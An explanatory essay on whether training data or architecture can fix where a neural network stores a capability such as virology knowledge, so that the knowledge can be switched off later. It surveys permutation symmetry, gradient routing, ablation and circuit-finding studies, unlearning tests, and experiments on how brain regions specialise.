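# Can Training Data Decide Where a Neural Network Stores Its Capabilities?

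## What it means for a capability to have a place in a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training uses data to set these numbers, and nobody assigns each one a role. Even so, some of a trained network's computation often happens in identifiable parts. A capability is a skill or piece of knowledge that a model has, as shown by its performance on a defined kind of data. Localisation is the degree to which a capability depends on one such part of the network and not on the rest.

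Suppose a developer wants a language model that is good at biology but whose virology capability can be switched off. That capability helps researchers create vaccines but could also help someone design a pathogen, so the developer would like to release a model without it to the public and give the full model to a vetted laboratory. If the capability were stored in one known part of the network, the developer could delete or lock that part and leave the rest alone. It is an open question whether a developer can arrange this in advance by choosing the training data or changing how training uses it.

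There are two other ways to remove a capability. Data filtering leaves the material that carries it, the forget data, out of training, so the model learns only from the remaining retain data. Post-hoc unlearning alters a finished model so that it no longer shows the capability. Neither suits the virology case very well. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an account of research by the company AE Studio with the AI developer Anthropic, notes that filtering produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. Making versions with and without virology therefore takes two full training runs, and covering every combination of four sensitive subjects would take sixteen. Unlearning needs only one run, but the technique the researchers tried merely suppressed the knowledge, and a small amount of further training brought it back. This was only one technique in one comparison,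 but it shows why a developer might prefer to deal with the capability during training.

### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output then goes to other neurons, which apply their own weights to it. A layer is a group of neurons side by side, and each layer works on the outputs of the layers below it.

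Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A head might copy information from each token to the next one. The MLP is a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

During training, the model predicts the next token, and the loss measures how bad the prediction was. The gradient measures how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly on its own. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats on more data. The weights start at random values, and a number called the seed fixes those values and the order of the data. Two runs on the same data with different seeds can produce models that perform about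 equally well but differ internally.

### Three senses of "where"

Saying that a capability such as virology has a place in a network could mean that a specific unit holds it, such as neuron 412 of layer 6, in every repeat of the training run. It could mean that a region holds it, such as the middle layers or a particular module. Or it could be a claim about concentration, meaning how many units the capability depends on, regardless of which ones. For example, virology might depend on twenty neurons in every run, but a different twenty each time.

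If virology is concentrated, the developer can train the model, find the neurons involved by ablation (switching parts off to see what the model then fails to do) and delete them, without knowing beforehand which neurons they are. Choosing the region in advance is better still, because it removes the search. The plan would fail if the capability were spread thinly over units that also do other work, and knowing which units those were would not help much.

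There is a fairly simple argument that data alone cannot put a capability in a named unit. Without this distinction, it is easy to mistake that argument for a proof that data cannot influence location at all.

### Why data cannot pick a neuron

A simple example network has two inputs, two neurons in its hidden layer (the layer between input and output) and one output. The input *v* counts the virology terms in a text and *c* counts the cell-biology terms. Neuron 1 has incoming weights (1, 0), so it responds only to *v*, and the output multiplies its response by 3. Neuron 2 has incoming weights (0, 1), so it responds only to *c*, and the output multiplies its response by −2. For a text with *v* = 4 and *c* = 1, the output is 3 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 10.

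If we now swap the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, neuron 2 responds to virology and neuron 1 to cell biology. This changes only the neurons' numbering, so the output is still 10, and it stays the same for every other text too.

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, give the general version in one line. Let W₁ hold a layer's incoming weights, W₂ its outgoing weights, σ the fixed function that each neuron applies, and P a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

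W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first step works because σ applies the same function to every neuron, so reordering before or after it gives the same result. The second works because Pᵀ undoes P. A layer of *m* neurons has *m*! such reorderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of the field, explains that attention heads within a layer can be reordered in the same way.

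So far the argument covers only finished networks. To reach a conclusion about data, it also needs two facts about training, which *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) states together. First, the usual random starting weights are equally likely in any order. Second, gradient training doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, so if two neurons swap starting weights, they also swap all their later updates.

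Suppose a training run ends with virology in neuron 1. An equally likely run starts with neurons 1 and 2 swapped, trains on the same data in the same order, and ends with virology in neuron 2. Every run has a counterpart like this, whatever the data contain. If a single neuron out of *m* ends up carrying the capability, each neuron had a 1/*m* chance of being the one, and no change to the mix of training data changes those odds. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) derives the equal odds formally and illustrates them with a network of two hidden neurons. In a plot of the output weights from 10,000 training checkpoints, the main cluster appears twice, once for each ordering of the neurons.

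However, the odds are equal only before anyone draws the seed. Once the starting weights exist, neuron 412 already differs from its neighbours, and a developer who inspected the weights could in principle choose data to exploit that difference. A developer could also keep the seed, repeat the run exactly and find virology in the same place, but neither method gives a rule that works for a new seed.

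### What makes one part different from another

The argument applies to parts of a network that have the same connections, the same distribution of starting weights and the same update rule, but many parts differ in at least one of these.

A head that uses another head's output must be in a later layer, so swapping them would break the computation. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore treats a head's position within its layer as arbitrary but its depth as something that might carry over between models. However, Trott's measurements show that depth also varies between seeds.

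Wiring can also separate parts. The first two layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, are split into two branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that one branch fills with black-and-white edge detectors and the other with colour detectors. They found the same division when the network was retrained and when it was trained on a different set of natural images. In an unsplit layer, a given feature is equally likely to end up at any neuron. The swap argument still applies to AlexNet's branches as wholes because they are built alike, so the seed determines which branch gets colour, even though the division recurs.

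Even that does not apply to a branch that differs from its neighbours. In one layer of InceptionV1, another image network, Voss and colleagues found all 30 curve-related features in a single branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, and put the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 10²⁰. That branch is smaller than the others and processes larger patches of the image, and either difference might explain why it specialises in curves. But a similar branch in the next layer down specialises in colour instead, so patch size alone cannot be the explanation.

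Lim and colleagues made individual neurons distinguishable by freezing some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values, in a different pattern for each neuron. The frozen weights had to be large, typically about 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained ones. They then trained pairs of these networks from different random starts and averaged each pair weight by weight. Averaging two ordinary networks this way usually hurts performance badly, because neuron 412 does one job in the first network and a different job in the second. The modified networks lost little performance, and sometimes none, which suggests that each neuron had taken on much the same job in both runs. The frozen weights make a capability's location repeatable, but they don't let a developer choose it, for example by putting virology in neuron 412.

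Bürgin and colleagues measure how much of a layer's symmetry has been lost by asking how large a neuron's weights must be to produce a given response on the inputs the layer receives. In one of their examples, two neurons each receive two of four input coordinates. One underlying signal is strong in a coordinate that neuron 1 receives and faint, at strength ε, in one that neuron 2 receives. A second signal has the reverse pattern. When ε is small, neuron 2 would need weights of around 1/ε to pick up the first signal. Training tends to favour small weights, so neuron 1 should learn that signal every time. When ε is 1, both neurons can read both signals with equally small weights, so they are interchangeable again even though the wiring has not changed. The data cannot determine which of two neurons learns a signal if the wiring leaves them interchangeable, but when the wiring distinguishes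 them, the data determine how much that difference matters.

Bürgin and colleagues argue that large frozen weights, which fix the places of capabilities firmly, also limit which features a layer can learn. They prove that a simple two-layer network with such weights cannot reach some targets.

A more direct way to give virology a place in the network is to reserve neurons for it. With gradient routing, a developer can add a block of neurons to each layer and apply a mask, a rule that lets virology text change only that block. The reserved neurons are then no longer interchangeable with the others, because the update rule treats them differently. Neurons within the block are still interchangeable with one another, but this does no harm because the developer intends to switch off the whole block.

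### What remains for the data to decide

Renumbering the neurons in a layer does not change how many of them share a capability or which layer they are in. The swap argument therefore does not apply to concentration or depth, and the training mix may well influence both.

The function a network computes does not determine how many neurons it is concentrated in. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that a network with spare neurons can compute exactly the same function with one neuron or with several copies splitting its contribution. For any positive input *x*, a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes 4*x*. Two ReLU neurons whose weights are all √2 contribute 2*x* each, for the same total. No test of the model's behaviour could distinguish the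 two arrangements, but ablating one neuron removes the whole contribution in the first case and half of it in the second.

Many training programs include weight decay, a mild penalty on the sum of the squared weights. It does not favor either arrangement in this example, because both have a sum of 8. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights fixes the pattern of similarities among a layer's responses to different inputs. But that pattern describes the layer as a whole, and in this example it is the same for one neuron as for two. Something else about training must determine how many neurons share a job, and the data are an obvious candidate.

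### What a developer can change

A developer who wants virology in a known part of the network has four levers.

- The training mix is what the data contain: the share of each kind of text, how often items repeat, what occurs together, and the order. Doubling the amount of virology or saving it all for the end of training would be changes to the mix.
- Labels or groupings mark which documents are virology, or sort the documents into sets.
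- Architecture is the layout of the network, including its depth, its branches and any modules set aside.
- Control of updates determines which weights a given example may change.

Only the first is strictly a matter of data, and the swap argument applies directly only to it. A label on a document affects location only when something connects the label to a part of the network. If the training program ignores the label, runs still pair off as before, and virology is as likely to end up in one twin as in the other.

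*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a design from Anthropic that makes that connection by combining three of the levers. Each layer has one large core MLP for general knowledge and a smaller auxiliary module for each sensitive dataset. The label on a batch of text determines which of these parts training may update. When the model is in use, the operator keeps the core running and switches each auxiliary module on or off.

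## Measuring where a capability sits

A developer who reserves neurons for virology needs to check that the capability is stored there. Several tests can help, and some take much more work than others. A tester would normally start with a quick one that can scan the whole network but gives only weak evidence, then use the results to decide where to run the more demanding tests.

### Selectivity

The test that needs the least compute is to run the model on virology text and on other text, and note which parts are more active on the virology. For an attention head, the tester can look at which tokens it attends to. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) does this for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Each test sequence contains a random token A followed by a random token B, then filler, then A again. At the second A, an induction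 head should attend to B. Xu compares the attention that goes to B with the share B would get if the head spread its attention evenly, and treats the head as a candidate if the ratio is at least 50. In a sequence of 256 tokens, a ratio of 50 means that about a fifth of the head's attention goes to B.

A part's selectivity does not show that the rest of the model uses it. A neuron that responds to virology text may only be detecting Latin names, and later layers may not use its output. In that study of heads that attend to the previous token, Trott likewise treats the attention pattern as necessary for the function but not enough to establish it.

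### Ablation

Researchers test whether part of a network matters by ablating it, usually by setting its output to zero. Xu trained a small model from six different seeds on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the text states a secret code and later asks for it. All six models learned the task, but each used different heads. In one of them, switching off four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while switching off four random heads in the same layer made no difference. Without this control, the drop might only show that losing any four heads in the first layer hurts accuracy.

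Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value, since a part's normal output may never be near it, and later layers may work poorly on inputs unlike any they have received before. Many researchers therefore replace the output with its average over a set of inputs.

Ablation can also find concentrated capabilities in models that nobody designed to have them. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random sets of attention heads in six Llama and Qwen models and used the resulting scores to estimate how much each head contributed. When they ablated the top five maths heads in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 784 heads, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by about 60 percentage points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by about one. Coding ability was less concentrated in some models. Ablating the top five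 coding heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on a programming test by only 12 points.

However, when Bair and colleagues instead kept the task's heads and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly, so the heads were not sufficient for the task, though they were necessary.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A part is necessary if the job fails without it, and sufficient if the part can do the job alone. The invented losses below are for a block of neurons in each of three networks tested on virology questions. A network that knows no virology would have a loss of 4.0.

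| Role of the block | Whole network | Block switched off | Only the block left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the whole job | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Does one step of the job | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Has a duplicate elsewhere | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If another part of the network duplicates the block's function, the block is sufficient for the capability but not necessary, and deleting it leaves the capability intact. For the same reason, if removing a part doesn't affect a capability, that does not prove the part is uninvolved. With gradient routing, the equivalent problem is leakage, the share of what unlabelled virology text could teach the network that ends up outside the reserved block.

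If the block does only one step, deleting it still raises the loss to 4.0. But the rest of the network may still contain most of the virology knowledge and lack only the step that retrieves it, which a little further training might rebuild. An ablation score cannot distinguish this case from one where the block does the whole job.

Sufficiency is hard to test in a language model, because a virology block cannot process a question once the tester has switched off everything that processes English. The developer needs the block to be necessary for virology, the rest of the network to hold little virology, and other abilities to remain when the block is switched off, but does not strictly need the block to work alone.

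### General damage that looks like removal

A part can be necessary for virology only because it is necessary for everything. Bair and colleagues found a few such attention heads, mostly in the first two layers, and call them universal heads. Ablating one of them in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the model's scores by 81 points on maths, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks. The damaged model kept writing a function that checks whether a number is prime, whatever programming problem it was given. A tester who looked only at the maths score could have concluded that this head stored the model's maths ability.

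The results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, are harder to interpret. In the two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head reduced the WMDP score to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The same ablation also reduced the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with the same format, to chance, but left several other benchmarks intact. Bair and colleagues think the head helps the model answer knowledge questions in multiple-choice form. If so, the model may still have the hazardous knowledge, and a question in another format might bring it out. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, they found no such head, and no method they tried cut the WMDP score by much.

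Researchers can guard against misleading results by testing plenty of retain data, including material in the same format as the forget test, and by comparing the damage with that caused by doing the same to random parts of the same size and type.

### Activation patching

Ablation can show that a part matters but not what it contributes. Activation patching is more specific. The tester runs the model on two inputs that differ in the property being studied, copies one part's activation (the numbers it outputs) from one run into the other, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

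Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example of a version called causal tracing. A language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The tester then restores the original activations at one token, over a few neighbouring layers, and leaves the rest of the input noisy. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.5. The restored activations have recovered

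(0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 54%

of what the noise destroyed.

This shows that information about the answer was present at that point in the computation. It does not show that the weights there store the fact, because these layers may only be passing on information from an earlier layer.

### Circuit discovery

Patching needs a separate run for every part, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so circuit discovery programs often approximate the effect. They multiply the difference in a part's activation between the two runs by the gradient for that activation, rather than for a weight. If a neuron's activation goes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.1, the predicted effect is 0.3. Calculating the gradients for every part at once takes little compute. The highest-scoring parts form a candidate circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out one computation.

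A circuit that passes an ablation test could still describe a capability poorly, because it might change from one example to the next or be the same for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for both problems in five models of two to four billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object, a multiple-choice question about coloured objects, and the easy and hard halves of a school science test. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top-scoring 10% of the model's parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons, then repeated both analyses with a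 second scoring method.

Whole components recurred often. In the median case, 89% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit under one scoring method and 78% under the other. But the circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Under the first method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Under the second, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average under the first method (shared components divided by all the components in either circuit), while the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The choice of method can therefore affect the resulting circuit more than the choice of task.

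The results for neurons were the opposite. Only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit were also in the task's circuit, yet ablating a task's own neurons lowered its score by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons. Different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for the two halves of the science test. The results held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

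Part of the overlap between component circuits comes from the size of the units. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical circuit has 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two circuits almost have to overlap. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block while using different neurons in it. But unit size can't be the full explanation, because in Llama and Qwen, where the circuits contained many more attention heads and overlapped less, ablating another task's circuit still damaged a task nearly as much as ablating its own.

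This seems to conflict with the finding of five maths heads. But Bair and colleagues looked only at attention heads, chose them by how much damage removing them caused, and set the universal heads aside, whereas these component circuits contain dozens of parts in most models and include the MLP blocks that every task uses. Li and Subramani also found an exception for addition. When they removed the components that only the addition circuit contained, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% of theirs. Arithmetic may just be unusually easy to localise, in which case it is a poor basis for conclusions about virology.

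Li and Subramani also tracked component circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a model whose developers released copies from many points during training. Here they used a stricter standard, counting a component as consistent only if it appeared in 95% of a task's examples. In the first 32 billion tokens of training, consistent components made up between 44% and 67% of an example's circuit, depending on the task. That share fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, then stayed at or below 26% for the rest of the main training run. So the model's circuits were most consistent across examples early on, when it could barely do most of the tasks.

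OLMo-2's training ends with a short phase on about 50 billion tokens of curated text. During this phase, the figure for the coloured-objects task rose to around 30%, while accuracy rose from 38% to 98%. On the task about who receives an object, the figure fell to 7%. The training mix may have caused these changes in localisation, but the developers also lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight update) during the same phase, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

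### The relearning test

Suppose the developer has deleted the virology block and the model now fails virology questions in every format. The remaining weights might still contain the knowledge, even if the model can't express it. To check, the tester fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on some virology text and records how quickly the capability returns.

The result means little without comparison to a model trained on data with the virology filtered out, because any good language model will learn some virology from virology text. If the ablated model recovers much faster than the filtered one, the deletion left some of the capability behind. If they recover at the same rate, that is good evidence that the capability was removed, though only for the kind and amount of fine-tuning tested.

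Another version of the test uses fine-tuning data that cannot teach the missing facts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the personal details of invented people. They split the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the details were stored. They then used several unlearning methods to try to remove the details of half of the groups, without giving the methods those locations.

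To score precision, they compared pairs of weights, one from the true location and one from elsewhere, and measured how often the method's changes singled out the right one. Random changes would score 0.5. SimNPO, the most effective existing method they tried, scored 0.515, while a simple method that was given the true location scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO did nearly as well as the simple method when judged only on the model's answers. It had made the model stop giving out email addresses while mostly changing weights that had nothing to do with them.

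Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions about other people and asked about each forgotten person 200 times. Email addresses leaked least from the model whose unlearning had used the true location, somewhat more after SimNPO, and a lot more after the other two methods. For numeric details, SimNPO did as well as the method that used the true location. Changing the right weights seems to help make removal last, but it isn't the only thing that matters, and a phone number is much simpler to remove than a field of biology.

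### Does finding the location help?

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that knowing where GPT-J stored a fact gave almost no help in choosing where to edit it, though many researchers had assumed it would. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in the six-billion-parameter model, then rewrote each fact by editing one MLP layer at a time. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Some layers were good places to edit regardless of where tracing had located the fact. When they tried erasing facts instead of rewriting them, the choice of layer again predicted success far better than tracing did.

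This is less damaging to the virology plan than it might appear, because an edit can override a fact from elsewhere in the network, while deleting a block affects only what that block contains. The locations found by causal tracing may also have been wrong.

Later work has tested that possibility, with mixed results. In 2025, Lee and colleagues extended the negative finding to unlearning, again using locations inferred after training. *LACUNA* then showed that true locations can help. But *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which the location of inserted information was known and could be identified accurately. This still did not predict which intervention would work better. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that the type of capability matters. Choosing parts by localisation beats random choice mainly for factual knowledge, which depends on MLP layers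 that keep their roles during further training. It helps less with skills that depend on attention heads, whose roles shift. This is mildly encouraging for virology, which is mostly factual knowledge.

On balance, locating a capability after training does not reliably show which part of the network to change, and even a correct location does not show how to change it. This is another reason to reserve a block for the capability before training and switch it off later.

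### Separate wiring with shared functions

Building a network from separate modules would avoid most of this testing if each module could be relied on to take on its own job. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether this happens in a very favourable setting. Their network has two modules of 25 neurons, each of which sees an image of a different handwritten digit. The network must name one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

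The experimenters varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. A standard measure of structural modularity, *Q*, is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two modules with no connections between them. With *p* at 10%, *Q* is 0.41, which most researchers would consider very modular. To measure what the modules had learned, Béna and Goodman trained a small classifier to read each digit from one module's activity, ablated each module in turn, and checked how closely each module's activity followed each digit. On all three measures, the modules specialised only weakly even when *Q* was above 0.4. Each held a good deal of information about the other's digit. An earlier version of the work, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used modules of 100 neurons, and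 two of its three measures began to rise only when *p* fell below 1%.

These networks are tiny, and a language model might behave differently. Still, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) similarly reports that methods for concentrating a network's weights inside modules reduce accuracy without giving the modules meaningful roles. It reports more success from making groups of neurons compete for inputs during training.

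Béna and Goodman found that modules specialised more when each had its own input, and when they were so small that neither could recognise both digits. Making the two digits in the data match more often reduced specialisation, because knowing one digit then revealed much about the other.

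## What brain development shows about experience and location

Brains routinely develop regions with their own jobs, whereas cutting most of the connections between two modules in Béna and Goodman's networks did not make each module specialize. Almost every literate adult has a patch of cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) that responds more to written words than to similar shapes, and it lies in roughly the same place whatever language the person reads. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so the patch can hardly have evolved for reading. Learning to read must therefore create the patch, with something else causing it to form in roughly the same place in each reader.

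The developer wants something similar for virology, so it matters what the other factor is. Most of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which estimates activity in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, from changes in the blood. Researchers call a region face-selective if its voxels respond more to faces than to other things. This selectivity test has the same weakness here as it does in a language model.

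### Nativism and neuroconstructivism

Nativists hold that genes mark out some parts of the mind for particular jobs and that experience only tunes them. Fodor (1983) made the best-known case for innate modules in *The Modularity of Mind*. Nativism offers a simple explanation of why face-selective regions appear in the same places in almost everyone.

In *Beyond Modularity*, Karmiloff-Smith (1992) argued that modules are mostly a product of development rather than its starting point. On her account, an infant begins with a few small biases, such as a tendency to attend to certain kinds of input, and parts of the brain gradually specialise as they process that input. This view became known as neuroconstructivism. In *Functional brain development in humans*, Johnson (2001) proposed a mechanism called interactive specialisation, in which a region responds to many things at first, and its interactions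 and competition with other regions then narrow its role.

Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996), in *Rethinking Innateness*, asked what "innate" could mean in a neural network. They distinguished three possibilities:

- Innate representations are connection strengths set in advance, so that a region knows something about faces before seeing one.
- Innate architecture covers the types of neuron a region has, how densely they connect, and which other regions they connect to.
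- Innate timing determines when a region matures, and so what it can learn from.

They argued that innate representations are rare in the cortex and that most innate influence on its development comes from architecture and timing. A language model normally starts with random weights, so it has no innate representations. Its developer chooses the architecture and controls timing through the order of the data and the learning rate.

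Both camps accept that genes and experience matter. They disagree about whether a region, before experience, has something specific to faces or a more general property that happens to suit them. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four infant monkeys, two of them from ten days old, and face patches were not reliably present until about 200 days. This gradual development fits neuroconstructivism but doesn't settle the question, because traits can also appear months after birth without being learned, as teeth do.

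*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a 2024 review, argues roughly that experience determines what the brain develops specialised regions for, while earlier maps and wiring determine where those regions form. If this is right and also applies to language models, the training mix could create a virology region but could not determine its location. The experiments below test these two claims separately by changing either the brain's wiring or its experience.

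### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

In a normal ferret, signals from the eyes and ears reach different parts of the cortex through different relay stations. Researchers at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory relay. Visual signals then reached what would normally be auditory cortex.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* that cells in auditory cortex came to respond most strongly to lines at particular angles. Cells that responded to similar angles were grouped together in an orderly map, as in visual cortex, although the map was less regular.

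That shows selectivity, but a further experiment in 2000 tested whether the ferrets used this cortex to see. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that they trained the animals to go one way for a light shown to the normal side and the other way for a sound. They then showed a light to the rewired side. If the ferrets had experienced it as a sound, they should have gone the way they had learned for sounds, but they responded as they did to lights.

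The researchers also did an ablation test. Makin and Krakauer (2023) report in *Against cortical reorganisation* that destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side barely affected the ferrets' performance, but when the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed, the animals largely stopped detecting the light while still responding to sounds. The rewired cortex was therefore necessary for this visual ability, although the ferrets saw less fine detail through it than through the normal pathway. The Pallas Lab, led by one of the experimenters, adds that later work found the remaining hearing functions of that cortex impaired.

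Makin and Krakauer accept these results but dispute what many neuroscientists have concluded from them. They argue that cortex counts as reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and uses that computation in behaviour. The ferrets had to detect a light, which does not require a map of line angles. Auditory cortex may have applied a general signal-detecting operation to whatever input it received, a possibility the original experimenters also raised. Makin and Krakauer also deny that cortex can take on an arbitrary function at any age.

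This objection matters less for a language model, because the neurons in a layer are interchangeable before training. More importantly for the developer, the researchers never changed the mix of experience. The ferrets lived with ordinary lights and sounds, and only the route from eye to cortex was different. The experiment shows that a visual capability can move when its wiring moves, which is evidence for the "where" half of the compromise.

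### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, did the opposite experiment. They left the wiring alone and removed one category, faces, from the animals' visual experience, much as data filtering does. They wore welders' masks while raising three macaques by hand, and kept them behind curtains so that they could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. The three macaques had toys, moving furry surrogates and daily play. Four control monkeys grew up with other monkeys.

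Brain scans of the controls consistently showed four or five face patches along the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the side of the brain. The face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent responses to faces there, or none that passed the statistical threshold. But they had strong patches for hands, which they saw every day, in roughly the same places as the controls' hand patches. They averaged 311 hand-selective voxels in that groove, compared with 202 in the controls. Their patches for bodies and scenes were also in the usual locations.

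Without seeing faces, the monkeys did not develop face patches, but their other patches formed in the usual places. Hand responses did not clearly take over the area where face patches normally form. They peaked deeper in the groove, where hand patches usually are, though Arcaro and colleagues do not rule out some competition for space.

They also tracked where the monkeys looked. In pictures that contained both faces and hands, the controls looked more at the faces and the deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The controls began looking more at faces before their face patches formed. Arcaro and colleagues therefore propose that an infant learns that faces are important and looks straight at them, so faces repeatedly activate the cortex that handles the centre of gaze, and that cortex comes to specialise in faces.

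The chain depends on a map that exists before the specialisation, and there is good evidence for one. Each part of the visual cortex responds mainly to one part of the visual field, an arrangement called retinotopy. *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* reports that newborn monkeys already have this map, including in the areas that later recognise objects. It predicted how far from the centre of gaze each area would respond, and the predictions differed by an average of 2.2 degrees from measurements taken when the same monkeys were older. The regions that would later respond to faces already favoured the centre. The map also developed normally in the face-deprived monkeys.

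A nativist can reply that the monkeys were born with a face region that withered from lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues answer that nobody has found a face-selective region, or a genetic marker for one, at birth, and that an innate region which appears only after experience of faces is almost impossible to distinguish from a learned one. This is a fair objection to that version of nativism, but it does not refute it, because the scans would look the same whether the region withered or never formed.

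Researchers also disagree about whether monkeys have an innate interest in faces. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, cites experiments in which monkeys raised without seeing faces still preferred them as evidence of a built-in representation. Arcaro and colleagues reexamined one of those experiments and pointed out that the deprived monkeys' preference was not statistically significant.

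Only three monkeys were deprived, so the group comparison is weak, but each animal showed the effect in repeated scans. The later review also reports something like a relearning test. After the deprivation ended and the monkeys saw faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normally raised animals. Filtering faces out of early experience therefore had lasting effects, at least on specialisation that a scanner can detect. A language model may well differ, since fine-tuning can teach it a great deal about a subject its developers had filtered out.

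### New categories in predictable places

The next experiment used categories that monkeys' ancestors had never encountered. Srihasam, Vincent and Livingstone (2014), in *Novel domain formation reveals proto-architecture in inferotemporal cortex*, gave seven young macaques touch screens in their home cages and taught them three sets of 26 symbols. One set had letters and digits, one had angular blocks like Tetris pieces, and one had cartoon faces. Each symbol in a set stood for a different number of drops of liquid, from 0 to 25. A monkey saw two symbols at a time and received the amount shown by the one it touched. The monkeys took six to eight months to learn a set, then practiced it for at least another month.

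Before training, no region responded differently to a symbol set and its control images. The controls were monkey faces for the cartoon faces, and similar unfamiliar shapes for the letters and blocks. After training, each set had its own patches. The main ones lay in a consistent order along the inferotemporal cortex, the region that recognises objects. Those for cartoon faces were nearest the natural face patches, followed by those for letters and then those for blocks.

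Different monkeys learned the sets in different orders, and this made no detectable difference to where the patches formed. Srihasam and colleagues included this comparison to test a version of constructivism in which location depends on when learning happens within a programmed course of development. Differences in skill can't explain the locations either, because the monkeys became about equally good at all three sets. Differences in function can't explain them, because all the symbols represented rewards. Something about the images themselves must have determined where the patches formed.

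Eccentricity, or distance from the centre of gaze, and curvature are both good candidates for what determined the locations. Curvature is a candidate because the cartoon faces are full of curves, the letters mix curves and straight lines, and the blocks have only straight edges. Srihasam and colleagues found gradients of both properties running across this cortex in roughly the same direction. In the four monkeys whose patches they compared with the gradients, the average order of the patches matched both. The match with eccentricity was more consistent across monkeys, but the monkeys had seen all the symbols at the same size and in the same way, so viewing habits cannot easily account for it. Srihasam and colleagues suggest that shape may have determined the locations and that the preference for curves may arise from the eccentricity map.

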